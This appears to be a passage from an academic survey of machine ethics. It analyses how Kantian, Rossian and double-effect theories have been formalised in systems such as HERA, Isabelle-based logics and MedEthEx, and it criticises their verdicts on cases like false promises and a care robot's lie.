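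The module also uses "end" in a different sense from Kant's. It treats Alice as an end when an action aims to bring about something good for her, such as her happiness. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that humanity is not a result to bring about. People already exist before anyone acts, and others must respect them whatever results they are pursuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borrowing a comparison from Christine Korsgaard, says humanity limits people's choices in a similar way to the desire to survive. People usually don't work at producing their own survival, but they avoid picking fights with mobsters because they want to survive.

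Kant's ethics does include aiming at other people's good. According to the encyclopedia, Kant holds that we should also further humanity, and duties such as helping others come from this. But those are wide duties, and Lindner and Bentzen use the idea of aiming at others' good to test strict ones.

### What the other person could agree to

Kant himself explains that a false promise is wrong because the lender "cannot possibly agree" to the way the borrower treats him. Onora O'Neill, as Formosa describes her view, takes this to mean that people must be able to prevent or change the action by refusing consent. A deceived person doesn't know what there is to refuse, and a coerced person's refusal makes no difference. Korsgaard also explains why deception is wrong in terms of what the victim could agree to.

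Formosa objects that O'Neill's test would rule out self-defence and lawful arrests, since both go ahead without the consent of the attacker or criminal. In his own version, an action passes if both people could share the end of interacting on the same terms, whatever further purposes each has. Two chess players, for example, agree to play by the rules even though each wants to win. A borrower who makes a false promise, by contrast, offers one set of terms and acts on another. In self-defence, Formosa says, the victim acts on the violent terms the attacker has already set.

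This gives quite different results from the module. In the tennis example in the table below, both players want to win a final, and losing counts as bad for the loser. The module's verdict on tennis follows from the definitions, and Formosa's verdicts on the taxi and the flowers are inferred from his account.

| Case | Module | Formosa's reading |
|---|---|---|
| False promise to a lender | Forbidden | Forbidden |
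| Taxi ride at an agreed fare, without aiming at the driver's good | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Flowers that Alice accepts, given to please Celia | Forbidden | Permitted, if Bob doesn't deceive her |
| Trying to win a tennis final | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Self-defence, without aiming at the attacker's good | Forbidden | Permitted |

Formosa's reading fits ordinary judgments better, but it would be harder to program. HERA's input file has fields for actions, background conditions, consequences, people, causal equations, effects and goals, but none for what a person knows or has agreed to. A designer could add two entries for each person, recording whether they know what the action is and whether their refusal would stop it.

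Checking for actual consent would still not be enough. Formosa describes three situations in which it doesn't settle the matter. An unconscious woman who needs CPR cannot consent. A criminal's refusal doesn't take away a police officer's authority to make an arrest. And someone who agrees to become a slave doesn't give anyone permission to enslave them, because the agreement is contrary to their own dignity. A consent-based module would need to handle all three, and the police example alone would require a theory of legitimate law.

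### The Kantian module permits the robot's lie

The difference between benefit and consent matters most for the care robot that lies to Mr. Smith. Lindner and colleagues give no Kantian verdict on this case, and Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss it, but their definitions and the original model are enough to derive one:

1. The lie causes a false belief, which is bad for Mr. Smith.
2. The false belief motivates him to exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy. His health is the robot's only goal, so the lie treats him as a means under both readings.
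3. His health is good for him, and the robot has no goal that is bad for him, so the lie also treats him as an end.
4. The lie affects nobody else in the model, so the module permits it.

Under the meritorious principle, the robot must lie if refraining has no goal, as in the drowning case, because lying is then the only option whose goal benefits anyone. If the robot would refrain to spare Mr. Smith a false belief, each option has a goal that benefits one person, and the robot may choose either.

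Kant would almost certainly have rejected the lie. Santa Clara University's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit*, which discusses this kind of robot, explains that for Kant, deceiving people treats them as mere means. He held that one must answer truthfully even when a murderer asks where an intended victim is hiding.

Many Kantians think Kant was too strict about lying to the murderer, so that example may not settle the matter. Formosa thinks it is sometimes permissible to deceive an aggressor. But he also says that nobody may bypass another person's consent to make them happier, even when right about what would do so. This rules out the robot's lie unless Mr. Smith is an exception. Formosa would allow a passer-by to stop a woman with temporary depression from jumping off a bridge, because she has a duty to herself not to destroy her rational capacities. A duty to keep fit is much weaker,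 since people may decide for themselves how and how far to develop their bodies. If Mr. Smith had severe dementia, the question would be what others may decide on his behalf, but the model does not represent his competence.

The module forbids lying to the murderer, because the murderer's false belief helps to save the victim and the liar isn't aiming at anything good for the murderer. But it allows the robot to deceive its patient. A moderate Kantian like Formosa would say roughly the reverse about both cases.

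A defender of the module could reply that a liar also aims at the false belief. If the modeller added that belief to the robot's goals, the module would forbid the lie because the belief is bad for Mr. Smith. But if the modeller likewise added the loss of the limb to Bob's goals, the module would forbid an amputation that Kant allowed, because the loss is bad for Bob. The two cases have the same structure in the model, since something bad for a person leads to something better for that person. They differ in that Bob chooses to lose his own limb, whereas nobody asks Mr. Smith whether he agrees to be deceived.

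### Helping the most people

The meritorious principle is supposed to represent Kant's wide, or imperfect, duties, but it leaves much less room for choice than they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes imperfect duties as requiring people to act on them "sometimes and to some extent", but the meritorious principle applies to every choice. For example, Bob may spend an evening playing the piano for his own enjoyment only if no permitted alternative has goals that benefit more than one person.

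Bader makes a similar objection to philosophers who treat humanity as a value to promote. He argues that, on their view, people could never pursue their own interests when they had a chance to do good, and they would have to help everyone, not only those in need.

Formosa's example of a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save several comrades is a good test. He thinks the jump is permissible but not required, because the soldier's dignity is equal to that of the others and three people do not have three times the dignity of one. Suppose that in the model the jump saves the comrades, the soldier's death does not itself help to save them, and the soldier could escape alone. Under Reading 1, the module permits both actions, and the meritorious principle then requires the jump because it benefits more people. Under Reading 2, the module forbids the jump because it affects the soldier badly without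 aiming at the soldier's good. Both results conflict with Formosa's view that the jump is optional.

The principle also counts people without considering how much they benefit. If Bob could either rescue Alice from drowning or cheer up two bored friends, it would tell him to cheer up the friends. Bob himself also counts as a beneficiary, so letting Alice drown to enjoy a picnic would tie with rescuing her, at one beneficiary each. Lindner and Bentzen suggest a possible second condition, that the agent should prevent harm to as many people as possible, which would break this tie in Alice's favour. But it would still favour the two friends over Alice if their boredom counted as harm.

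One advantage of the principle over Kant's own account is that it requires Bob to save Alice now, which a duty that never specifies particular acts may not do. Scholars disagree about whether a wide duty can ever require a specific act. A more faithful module would have to check whether Bob helps people often enough over his life, but a HERA model describes only one choice.

Lindner and Bentzen could not model Kant's other wide duty, to develop one's talents. In their example, Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Both plans have goals that are good for Bob and neither uses anyone else, so the module permits both, and the meritorious principle does not rank one above the other. Lindner and Bentzen decline to extend the example with people who would enjoy Bob's art, because Kant thought people owe this duty to themselves. They also say it isn't clear to them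 what advancing humanity could mean beyond the feeling of happiness. Formosa would answer that it means cultivating rational capacities, including memory, understanding and taste. The model does not represent capacities, so it cannot distinguish a talent Bob develops from one he wastes.

### One formula for all of Kant

Even a perfect humanity module would represent only one of Kant's formulas. Researchers have formalized the universal law formula separately. The autonomy formula requires people to act as if they were making universal laws through their maxims. The kingdom of ends formula requires them to act on laws fit for an ideal community in which every rational being is both a lawmaker and an end. The module does not represent this shared lawmaking, because its models include people only as recipients of good and bad effects.

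Kant said his formulas are all versions of "precisely the same law". Some scholars take this to mean that every formula produces the same duties, in which case a faithful humanity module would give the right verdicts for all of them. Others doubt that the universal law formula can explain all the duties Kant derives from the humanity formula. Korsgaard has argued that the universal law formula permits lying to the murderer at the door but the humanity formula does not. Lindner and Bentzen take no position on how the formulas are related.

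The dispute also affects whether anyone could build a separate humanity module. Formosa describes three views:

- Barbara Herman thinks the humanity formula only tells people to obey the moral law, and that the universal law formula states what this law requires. On this view, a humanity module could not work on its own.
- Allen Wood thinks it needs additional premises about which actions express respect or disrespect. The modeller would have to supply these.
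- O'Neill thinks people can apply the formula by itself, and Formosa agrees.

The module also omits Kant's account of motive. Kant thought an action has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is a duty, so doing the right thing out of self-interest accords with duty but has no moral worth. A module that reports only permissibility doesn't have to judge moral worth, but this one forbids some actions that merely lack it. Suppose Bob rescues Alice only to collect a reward. The module classifies her as a means because her survival leads to his goal, and not as an end because the reward does nothing for her. It therefore forbids the rescue and permits him to let her drown. Kant would presumably say that Bob should save her, but that saving her for the reward has no moral worth.

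### Whether building a Kantian machine violates Kant's ethics

Ryan Tonkens, in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009), objected to building Kantian machines at all. A machine that truly was a Kantian moral agent would be rational and autonomous, and therefore an end in itself. But its designers would create it to serve human purposes, treating it merely as a means, and would decide its rules in advance, denying it the freedom that a Kantian agent must have. If Tonkens is right, people who accept Kant's ethics should not build such a machine.

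One reply is that creating someone for a purpose does not mean treating them *merely* as a means. Parents may have a child partly for company in old age and still respect the child as a person. But children can grow up and reject their parents' plans, so the reply is much less convincing for a machine whose designers have made sure it can never reject theirs.

A Kantian could also argue that a machine does not lack autonomy just because it cannot act wrongly. Kant described a holy will, which has no temptations and always does what morality requires, and considered it good. The difficulty is that a holy will follows the moral law through its own reason, whereas someone else chose the rules for Tonkens's machine. A machine that could understand and endorse the reasons for those rules might still count as autonomous, since human beings also learn their first moral rules from other people.

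The simplest reply to Tonkens's objection is that existing systems are not moral agents in Kant's sense. HERA's Kantian module checks formulas that Lindner and Bentzen wrote, and it has no ends of its own for anyone to disrespect. This fits Bench-Capon's view that the moral reasoning belongs to the designers. The reply gives up the claim that the machine itself is a Kantian agent, but Lindner and Bentzen's test of permissibility does not need that claim.

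## Kant's universal law formula in formal logic

Kant's formula of universal law looks easier to program than his formula of humanity because it doesn't require a record of who benefits from an action or who has consented to it. The agent states a maxim, imagines that everyone acts on it and checks for a contradiction, which computers are good at finding. Singh and Olson believe that a richer formal language can make a module more faithful to its theory. If they are right, it should help with this formula.

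### Why consistency alone is not enough

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three views of how a machine might apply the formula. Dyoub and colleagues summarize them:

- Mere consistency: the machine deduces from the facts whether each maxim is forbidden, permissible or obligatory.
- Commonsense practical reasoning: the machine also uses everyday knowledge, including the conditions under which a maxim would be defeated.
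- Coherency: the machine builds up a system of maxims and revises it when a new one arrives, much as people revise their beliefs.

Testing maxims only for consistency rules out few immoral ones, because immoral maxims rarely contradict themselves. In an example from Olson, Karli wants money to travel and considers promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. The statement that everyone who needs money does this is not contradictory. A contradiction appears only when someone adds that lenders would notice and stop believing such promises. Powers warned in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that without such additions the test may be vacuous, forbidding only obviously contradictory maxims.

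The added facts also have exceptions. Lenders go on believing promises even though some borrowers lie. In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes an old conclusion, so a rule such as "lenders believe promises" must hold without exception. A non-monotonic logic lets a program draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it after learning more. Powers looked to one such logic, Raymond Reiter's default logic, but did not implement any of the three views. In the reprinted *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), he says he wanted only a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, and he suspected that many people do no better.

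### Three readings of "contradiction"

Even with the facts in place, the result depends on which of Olson's three readings of "contradiction" the module uses:

- Logical: the action becomes impossible once everyone acts on the maxim. If everyone in need of money made false promises, the practice of promising would disappear and Karli would have no promise to make.
- Teleological: the universalized maxim conflicts with a purpose that rational agents have by nature. Murder, for example, would conflict with the natural purpose of happiness.
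- Practical: the action stops working. Karli's promise no longer gets her the money because Jan doesn't believe it.

The logical reading has difficulty with acts that do not depend on any social practice. Singh repeats a standard example of a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Every mother could do this without logical contradiction. The practical reading, which Singh and Olson take from Korsgaard, is instead about causes, and tests whether the action would still achieve its purpose if everyone acted that way. The mother has to be alive to sleep, but in a world where mothers kill crying children, her own mother might have killed her. The teleological reading can also forbid such acts, but it requires assuming that people have natural purposes.

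### Singh's version in a theorem prover

Singh works in Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs and checks them. The starting point is an existing deontic logic, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in circumstances B. Singh adds Kant's formula to it as an axiom, using about 100 lines of code. A maxim has three parts (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". The main definitions are:

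1. An agent wills a maxim if the agent does A whenever C holds.
2. A maxim is effective if G comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim.
3. A maxim is not universalizable if it is not effective when everyone wills it.
4. If a well-formed maxim is not universalizable, it is forbidden.

Singh then uses the system to prove that lying is forbidden and joking is permissible. Singh assumes that if everyone uttered a certain falsehood, nobody would believe it. A lie would then fail because its goal requires someone to believe it, whereas a joke can still amuse people who know it is untrue. The result reproduces a distinction Korsgaard drew in reply to critics who thought Kant would have to ban jokes.

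The printed definition of "well-formed" seems to undermine these results. It is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal. But Singh writes "C does not contain A" as ¬(C → A), which in standard logic is true only where C holds and the agent does not do A, and the definition requires this in every possible world. The agent of a well-formed maxim therefore never does the act and so, by the first definition, never wills the maxim. Because there is no world where everyone wills it, "If everyone wills it, it is not effective" is automatically true, and the axiom forbids the maxim. "When I am thirsty, I will drink water to quench my thirst" would be forbidden if it were well-formed in this sense.

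This conclusion follows from the definitions as printed. Singh does not draw it, but two details in the paper fit it. The proof that lying is forbidden cites neither the definition of lying nor the assumption about trust, so the same steps would work for any well-formed maxim. And when Singh used an automatic checker to show that the axiom adds something to the original logic, the checker returned a maxim with no content (one person, one world, circumstances that hold, an act not done and a goal not reached), which already counts as not universalizable.

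The proof about joking is harder to explain. If the axiom forbids every well-formed maxim, a proof that a well-formed joke is permissible can succeed only if its assumptions contradict each other or if the code allows an act to be both forbidden and permissible.

None of this shows up in Singh's eight tests. Several check whether the system can forbid something, such as killing, but none checks whether it permits a harmless maxim. A likely repair is to require only one possible world in which the circumstances hold without the act and the goal. That would still exclude the breakfast maxim that led Singh to add the condition. Singh would have to rerun the consistency check and the proofs with the weaker condition.

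### Kim and colleagues' universalization principle

Kim and colleagues test the agent's reasons instead of a goal. They argue that anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an action must take them to justify it for everyone to whom they apply. Their generalization principle for agent a, with reasons C and action A, is:

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The arrow ⇒ₓ means that x regards the reasons as justifying the action. The formula is the generalization test they combine with utility and autonomy. It makes explicit that the agent's own reasons must still apply when everyone acts on them.

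Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install better security and the thief could no longer get away with it. The same problem arises for an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner. If all ambulance drivers did so, other motorists would start to ignore sirens.

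Kim and colleagues say explicitly that their principle produces a "test proposition" about the world, which people or machine learning then check, for instance by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. Their formula builds on Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018). Kim and colleagues say they borrow logical notation without defining a deductive system or a formal semantics. They also say that their principle has roots in Kant's formula but differs from it, so they claim less fidelity to Kant than Singh does.

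### The rules of Olson's logic

Olson wants the contradiction to follow from an account of what it means to act for a purpose. In this logic, a maxim has two parts and is written For(φ₁, φ₂), meaning "I will do φ₁ to achieve φ₂". Karli's maxim is For(Karli makes Jan a false promise, Karli has travel money). φ₁ can also be an omission. Six rules govern these statements:

1. If an action causes a result and the action occurs, the result occurs too.
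2. An agent who wills something does not will its opposite.
3. If φ implies ψ, an agent who wills φ also wills ψ.
4. Willing anything has preconditions, one of which is being alive.
5. An agent who acts on a maxim does the action and wills the purpose.
6. If an agent acts on a maxim, the action causes the purpose.

The sixth rule sounds too strong, since people often fail, but Olson assumes that all agents are rational.

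The logic turns a maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "everyone", while people named only in the action become "someone". Karli's maxim therefore becomes "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone". Olson calls this a working solution, because philosophers have found it hard to say which details of a maxim should carry over into the universal law.

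The test supposes that Karli wills both her maxim and its universal law. The maxim is forbidden if this supposition and the background facts lead to a contradiction, and permissible otherwise. Unlike the Golden Rule, the test does not require Karli to like the universal law, only to be able to will it together with her maxim.

### The false promise proof

Olson gives Karli three background facts:

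- B1: Someone else also wills to have travel money.
- B2: Promising to repay gets someone the money only if the other person believes the promise.
- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, she wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
2. By B3, she wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
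3. By B2, she wills that her own false promise does not cause her to have the money.
4. In willing her maxim, she also wills that it does cause this.
5. Rule 2 says that she cannot will both, so the maxim is forbidden.

The proof relies mainly on B3, which is false of the real world because it implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's own promise is false, so willing her maxim gets to step 2 without B1 or the universal law. Olson does not mention this, but it follows from the rules and means that the proof reaches Kant's verdict without needing Kant's test. If the description of the world includes even one dishonest borrower, B3 also implies that an honest promise cannot get anyone money, and the logic forbids honest borrowing too.

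This is the problem of exceptions that Powers raised. Olson acknowledges that the practice of promising survives occasional lies, and that the quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express this. Olson plans to add others, such as "most" and "few".

That would help, but the result would then depend on how many people have a reason to act on the maxim. Suppose lenders stop believing promises once more than half are false. If only 1% of borrowers want money for travel, all of them could lie without destroying trust, and Karli's maxim would pass. The broader maxim of lying to get money for any purpose would still fail, so the verdict would depend on how someone describes what Karli is doing.

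### Murder and refusing to help

In the murder example, Karli kills Jan, a rival candidate, to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely. Murder secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer, and somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli. She therefore wills a world in which her crime does not secure the job, while her maxim commits her to willing that it does. The contradiction requires the universal law, because murdering Jan does not by itself put Karli in danger.

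The last example is a maxim of never helping anyone, so as to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wills leisure time and that nobody can stay alive without help at some point, if only as an infant. If everyone who willed leisure refused to help, nobody would help Karli and she would not be alive. But willing anything requires being alive, so she wills both that she is alive and that she is not.

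Olson uses the difference between these contradictions to separate strict duties from wide ones. The false promise and the murder produce a "contradiction in conception", in which Karli wills that her action does and does not cause her purpose, so she has a strict duty never to do such things. Refusing to help produces a "contradiction in the will", which involves something that all willing requires, so she has a wide duty to help sometimes and to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kant's own division similarly. A duty is strict if the maxim is inconceivable in a world where everyone follows it, and wide if the maxim is conceivable there but nobody could rationally will it.

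This is more ambitious than Singh's system, which has no such division, but the definitions do not quite succeed. A maxim meets each definition if a particular pair of opposed statements follows when Karli wills the maxim and its universal law. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so every forbidden maxim meets both definitions. A designer could look instead at which contradiction a given proof reaches. Even then, murder could fall into either class, because a murdered Karli is not alive and the proof could end there. Olson notes that philosophers disagree about which kind of contradiction murder involves.

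### A duty to help for the sake of leisure

In this logic, a maxim is obligatory if its opposite is forbidden. The opposite reverses the action but keeps the purpose. Since the maxim of never helping anyone for the sake of leisure is forbidden, Olson concludes in a corollary that Karli must help someone for the sake of leisure.

Kant would not recognize this duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person who acts from duty is not moved by a prospective outcome, and that the wide duty to others is a duty to contribute to their happiness, which has nothing to do with Karli's free time. The corollary gets the purpose wrong, even though Olson criticizes earlier systems for ignoring purposes.

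The duty may also be impossible to fulfil. Under rule 6, Karli can act on this maxim only if helping causes her to have leisure, and helping usually takes up time. If the model includes the fact that helping does not cause leisure, willing the obligatory maxim leads to a contradiction too, so the logic both requires and forbids Karli to help for the sake of leisure. Olson's logic would then fail one of Singh's tests, which is that obligations never contradict each other.

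A more faithful version would conclude only that Karli must not adopt the policy of never helping. It would not specify her reason for helping, and would need a separate rule requiring her to adopt other people's happiness as an end.

### What an agent wills

Rule 3 already makes the trolley bystander will the death on the sidetrack. Olson defends the rule by saying that people who are committed to something must also be committed to whatever they know it entails. But people may take a long flight knowing that it will give them jet lag without being committed to having jet lag, and would be glad to avoid it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant holds that rational agents will the necessary means to their ends, which does not extend to every side effect of those means. Rule 3 as written does not even require the agent to foresee the side effect.

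The proofs also use rule 3 with particular facts about the actual world, such as B1, which causes a more serious problem. In standard logic, every statement implies every true statement. An agent who wills anything therefore wills every fact in the description. If the description includes the fact that Karli has no travel money, she wills to have none, and rule 2 prevents her from willing to get some.

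The same difficulty affects Olson's example of a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life. Olson says the logic permits this but does not prove it. The universal law is that everyone who wills to save someone's life cuts into that person. If the description includes a nurse who also wills to save the patient but does not cut, the universal law is false. By rules 2 and 3, the surgeon then cannot will it, so the maxim is forbidden.

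Logicians usually avoid this by applying a rule like the third only to implications that hold whatever the particular facts are. Olson could do the same and list separately which general facts, such as how trust works, remain true in the imagined world. This would remove the problem with the nurse example, but the surgeon example would still have a different one. If the patient's relatives and friends all cut too, the patient would probably die, and cutting would no longer be an effective way to save anyone.

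### The tennis player

Harmless maxims can fail even when the rules work as intended. Suppose Karli plays tennis on Sunday mornings in order to have the courts to herself, because everyone else plays at other times. Olson does not discuss this case, but it has the same structure as the murder proof:

| Step | Murder | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| When the action works | Only if nobody murders Karli | Only if nobody else plays on Sunday morning |
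| Another person's purpose | To be hired over Karli | To have the courts to themselves |
| What the universal law adds | That person murders Karli | That person plays on Sunday morning |
| Result | Murder does not secure the job | Playing then does not get her empty courts |

In each case, Karli wills that her action does and does not achieve its purpose, so the logic forbids both actions. It even classifies the tennis maxim as a contradiction in conception, which would give her a strict duty never to play on Sunday mornings for the reason in her maxim. But her tennis plan harms and deceives nobody. It depends on other people choosing differently, as many ordinary plans do, such as leaving early to avoid traffic.

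Whether the maxim passes depends on how the modeller writes the action. If "Sunday morning" is a separate name inside the action, the logic generalizes it just as it generalizes Jan, and the universal law becomes "everyone who wants the courts to themselves plays at some time". People could then spread their games over the week, and the maxim might pass. If the time is part of a single action called "play Sunday tennis", the maxim fails. The modeller has no moral reason to choose one version over the other.

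Kim and colleagues' principle has trouble with the same case. If Karli's reasons are that she wants empty courts and that the courts are empty on Sunday mornings, the second reason becomes false once everyone with those reasons acts on them, as in the watch theft.

### Replies open to a defender

The most natural reply is that Karli's real maxim mentions her circumstances. Her maxim is to play when a court is free, and everyone could follow it, since people who found the courts full would come back later. The surgeon's maxim would similarly apply only to trained surgeons whose patients need an operation. Both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Singh include circumstances in Kant's standard form of a maxim.

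Olson left circumstances out because allowing them lets people tailor a maxim until it passes. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which hardly anyone else could act on. Neither Olson nor Singh has a rule for deciding which circumstances are relevant, so the modeller may still need moral judgment, as Olson concedes.

A defender could also blame the practical reading rather than the logic. Philosophers have long used coordination cases against universalization tests, and if Korsgaard's reading does forbid Karli's tennis, a faithful module should forbid it too. The counterexample would then count against the theory and not against the formalization's fidelity. But Kantians who defend the practical reading would presumably describe the maxim more carefully before testing it, and the logic leaves out that step. They could also point out that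 a liar depends on other people keeping a rule that the liar breaks, whereas Karli would not mind if her neighbours thought exactly as she does about when to play. The logic cannot express this difference because it checks only whether the action would still work.

The philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu suggests a more modest use, in which the formula helps people create and test maxims for AI systems without making those systems Kantian moral agents. For this purpose, a proof is useful even when its verdict is wrong, because someone who disagrees with the verdict on tennis can find the background fact or rule responsible and dispute it. In Olson's logic, however, prohibitions are much easier to check than permissions. One contradiction is enough to forbid a maxim, but permitting one requires a proof that no contradiction follows, and no general procedure can provide that for a logic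 this expressive. A program that searched for an hour and found no contradiction in the surgeon's maxim would still not have proved it permissible.

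## Deontology as forbidden acts, weighed duties and double effect

The Kantian modules are designed to derive what is forbidden from facts about people and purposes. Other non-utilitarian systems attach moral labels to acts, weigh several duties against each other, or use the principle of double effect.

### Labelling the act

In Bonnemains and colleagues' deontological module, a function called `DecisionNature` labels each decision good, neutral, bad or undetermined. The module accepts good and neutral decisions, rejects bad ones and leaves the rest undetermined. Bonnemains and colleagues say they "will not explain further here how this function works", and in their examples they supply the labels themselves.

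They label throwing the switch in the trolley case neutral. In a variant where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path, they label the push bad. Many deontologists would agree with both labels. But philosophers have argued for decades about why the two acts differ, and the module receives the difference as an input.

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that labelling is hard, pointing out that people would judge denouncing a criminal differently from denouncing someone in 1945. But their function takes only the decision as input, not the state of the world, so it can separate the two denunciations only if the modeller has already noticed the moral difference and entered them as different decisions.

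HERA's version of deontology is the second model of the care robot, where the modeller assigns −1 to the act of lying. Lindner and colleagues call this adopting "a deontologist standpoint". Only the double effect module uses the number, and it works there as a yes-or-no label, since an act fails the first condition whether its value is −1 or −1,000.

An act labelled as forbidden stays forbidden however much good it would do, and many deontologists believe in constraints like that. But the labels give no reason for forbidding the act. If a modeller assigned −1 to telling the truth, HERA would forbid it in the same way. The modules contain the conclusion of someone's deontological reasoning but none of the reasoning. That is fine by Bench-Capon's standard, but it means the robot can't explain a prohibition beyond saying "the act is bad".

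A written code of conduct would be slightly better than labelling acts individually, because a general rule such as "do not deceive patients" can apply to acts that nobody has labelled, and a user can dispute the rule. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) lists several systems that forbid any act violating a prohibition in a code.

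Sarmiento and colleagues also criticize models that include the victim's death in the act of pulling the trolley's lever. This makes the act bad in itself, as if the bystander had shot someone. They recommend modelling the lever as something that moves the trolley and having the program compute who dies as a result.

### Ross's duties and fixed weights

Ross listed seven prima facie duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, not harming others and improving oneself. He offered no general ranking of them and left people to judge which duty is weightiest when they conflict in a particular case.

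Anderson and colleagues worry that this lets people rationalize whatever they want to do. They also say the theory can contradict itself, because an act may be right according to one duty and wrong according to another. Ross has a good answer to the second complaint. A prima facie duty only counts for or against an act, and the overall judgment determines whether the act is right.

The program W.D., named after Ross, gives each duty a weight. For each possible action, it multiplies each duty's weight by how far the action satisfies or violates that duty, then adds up the results. It recommends the action with the highest total. The calculation resembles JEREMY's, with duties in place of people. Fixed weights are close to the general ranking of duties that Ross refused to give.

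### What MedEthEx learned

MedEthEx, a later program by the same team, learns from ethicists' verdicts. It uses three of the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: nonmaleficence (not harming), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. It handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

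In one training case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The scores for the two actions are:

| Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference in favour of trying again | +2 | +2 | −2 |

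Accepting the patient's refusal gets +1 for autonomy, rather than the +2 it would get if the refusal were fully autonomous, because the patient's decision rests on a false belief. The project's ethicist judged that the health worker should try again to change the patient's mind.

From four such cases, the program learned to prefer one action to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Autonomy favours the action by 3 or more.
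2. Nonmaleficence counts against it by at most 1, beneficence by at most 3 and autonomy by at most 1.
3. Nonmaleficence favours it by 1 or more, and autonomy counts against it by at most 2.
4. Beneficence favours it by 3 or more, and autonomy counts against it by at most 2.

The cancer case meets the third condition. Anderson and colleagues put the resulting principle in words, saying that a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any preventable harm or give up a large improvement in the patient's life. They report that the principle also gives the right answer in the other 14 of the dilemma's 18 possible cases.

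Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, describe MedEthEx as computing a weighted sum, but Anderson and colleagues say that such weights cannot express how the duties are related. Their own cases prove the point. In another one, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the health worker should accept. The differences in favour of accepting are −4, −4 and +3. Let n, b and a be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy:

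- The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4n + 4b, so a must be larger than n + b.
- The cancer case requires 2n + 2b > 2a, so a must be smaller than n + b.

No set of weights can satisfy both, but MedEthEx does because its first condition treats full autonomy as a threshold that no amount of benefit to the patient can outweigh.

### How close this is to Ross

MedEthEx is closer to Ross than W.D. is, since the winning duty depends on how much is at stake for each duty. But it replaces judgment with a finished rule that uses only three scores. Suppose the doctor had promised the cancer patient never to raise chemotherapy again. Ross would count the promise against raising it again, but the promise doesn't change the three scores, so MedEthEx would still recommend doing so.

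Outside its original dilemma, the rule can also prefer an action that is worse on all three duties. An action that scores worse than its alternative by 1 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy meets the second condition, so the program would prefer it. This cannot happen in the 18 cases, where the options always differ by at least 2 on autonomy. Anderson and colleagues admit that the region the condition covers is "somewhat speculative" and expect to revise it when a counterexample turns up. They also plan to try the principle on other dilemmas involving the same duties, which could produce a counterexample.

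The scores also depart from Ross, though less obviously. Accepting the patient's refusal of the antibiotic gets −2 for nonmaleficence because the worker could have prevented his death, although the infection kills him. Ross separated the duty not to harm people from the duty to do them good, and Anderson and colleagues themselves use this distinction to explain why it is wrong to kill one person to save five. If failing to prevent a death violates nonmaleficence, then refusing to kill the one violates it five times, and the explanation no longer works.

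GenEth extends the method to other domains and doesn't start from a fixed list of duties. According to *GENETH*, users can trace each clause of a learned principle to the cases it came from and cite those cases as justification. This is an advantage over a bare label, but a cited case, like a precedent, doesn't explain why the ethicists decided it as they did. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, return to weights, but attach them to the reasons for and against an action and estimate them with machine learning.

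Agreement with ethicists doesn't show that a program follows Ross either. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, consider the Andersons' case of a robot that must decide when to override an elderly patient's autonomy. They argue that a form of hedonistic act utilitarianism that only requires an act to produce enough welfare gives the same verdict as the duty-based theory.

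### Three versions of double effect

Double effect has more internal structure than a label or a set of scores. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalize it in one of their richer logics. Bonnemains and colleagues have a simpler version with three rules. The two compare with HERA's five conditions as follows:

| Requirement | Lindner and colleagues (HERA) | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Bonnemains and colleagues |
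|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Its utility is zero or more | It is not forbidden | Its label is good or neutral |
| Intention | The agent intends something good and nothing bad | The same | Assumed, since nobody designs the agent to do evil |
| Means | No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one | No bad effect is a means to a good one | No bad fact leads to a good one |
| Proportion | Direct consequences add up to more than zero | Net utility exceeds a chosen threshold | Bad facts are proportional to good ones |
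| Reluctance | None | The agent would rather not have to act | None |

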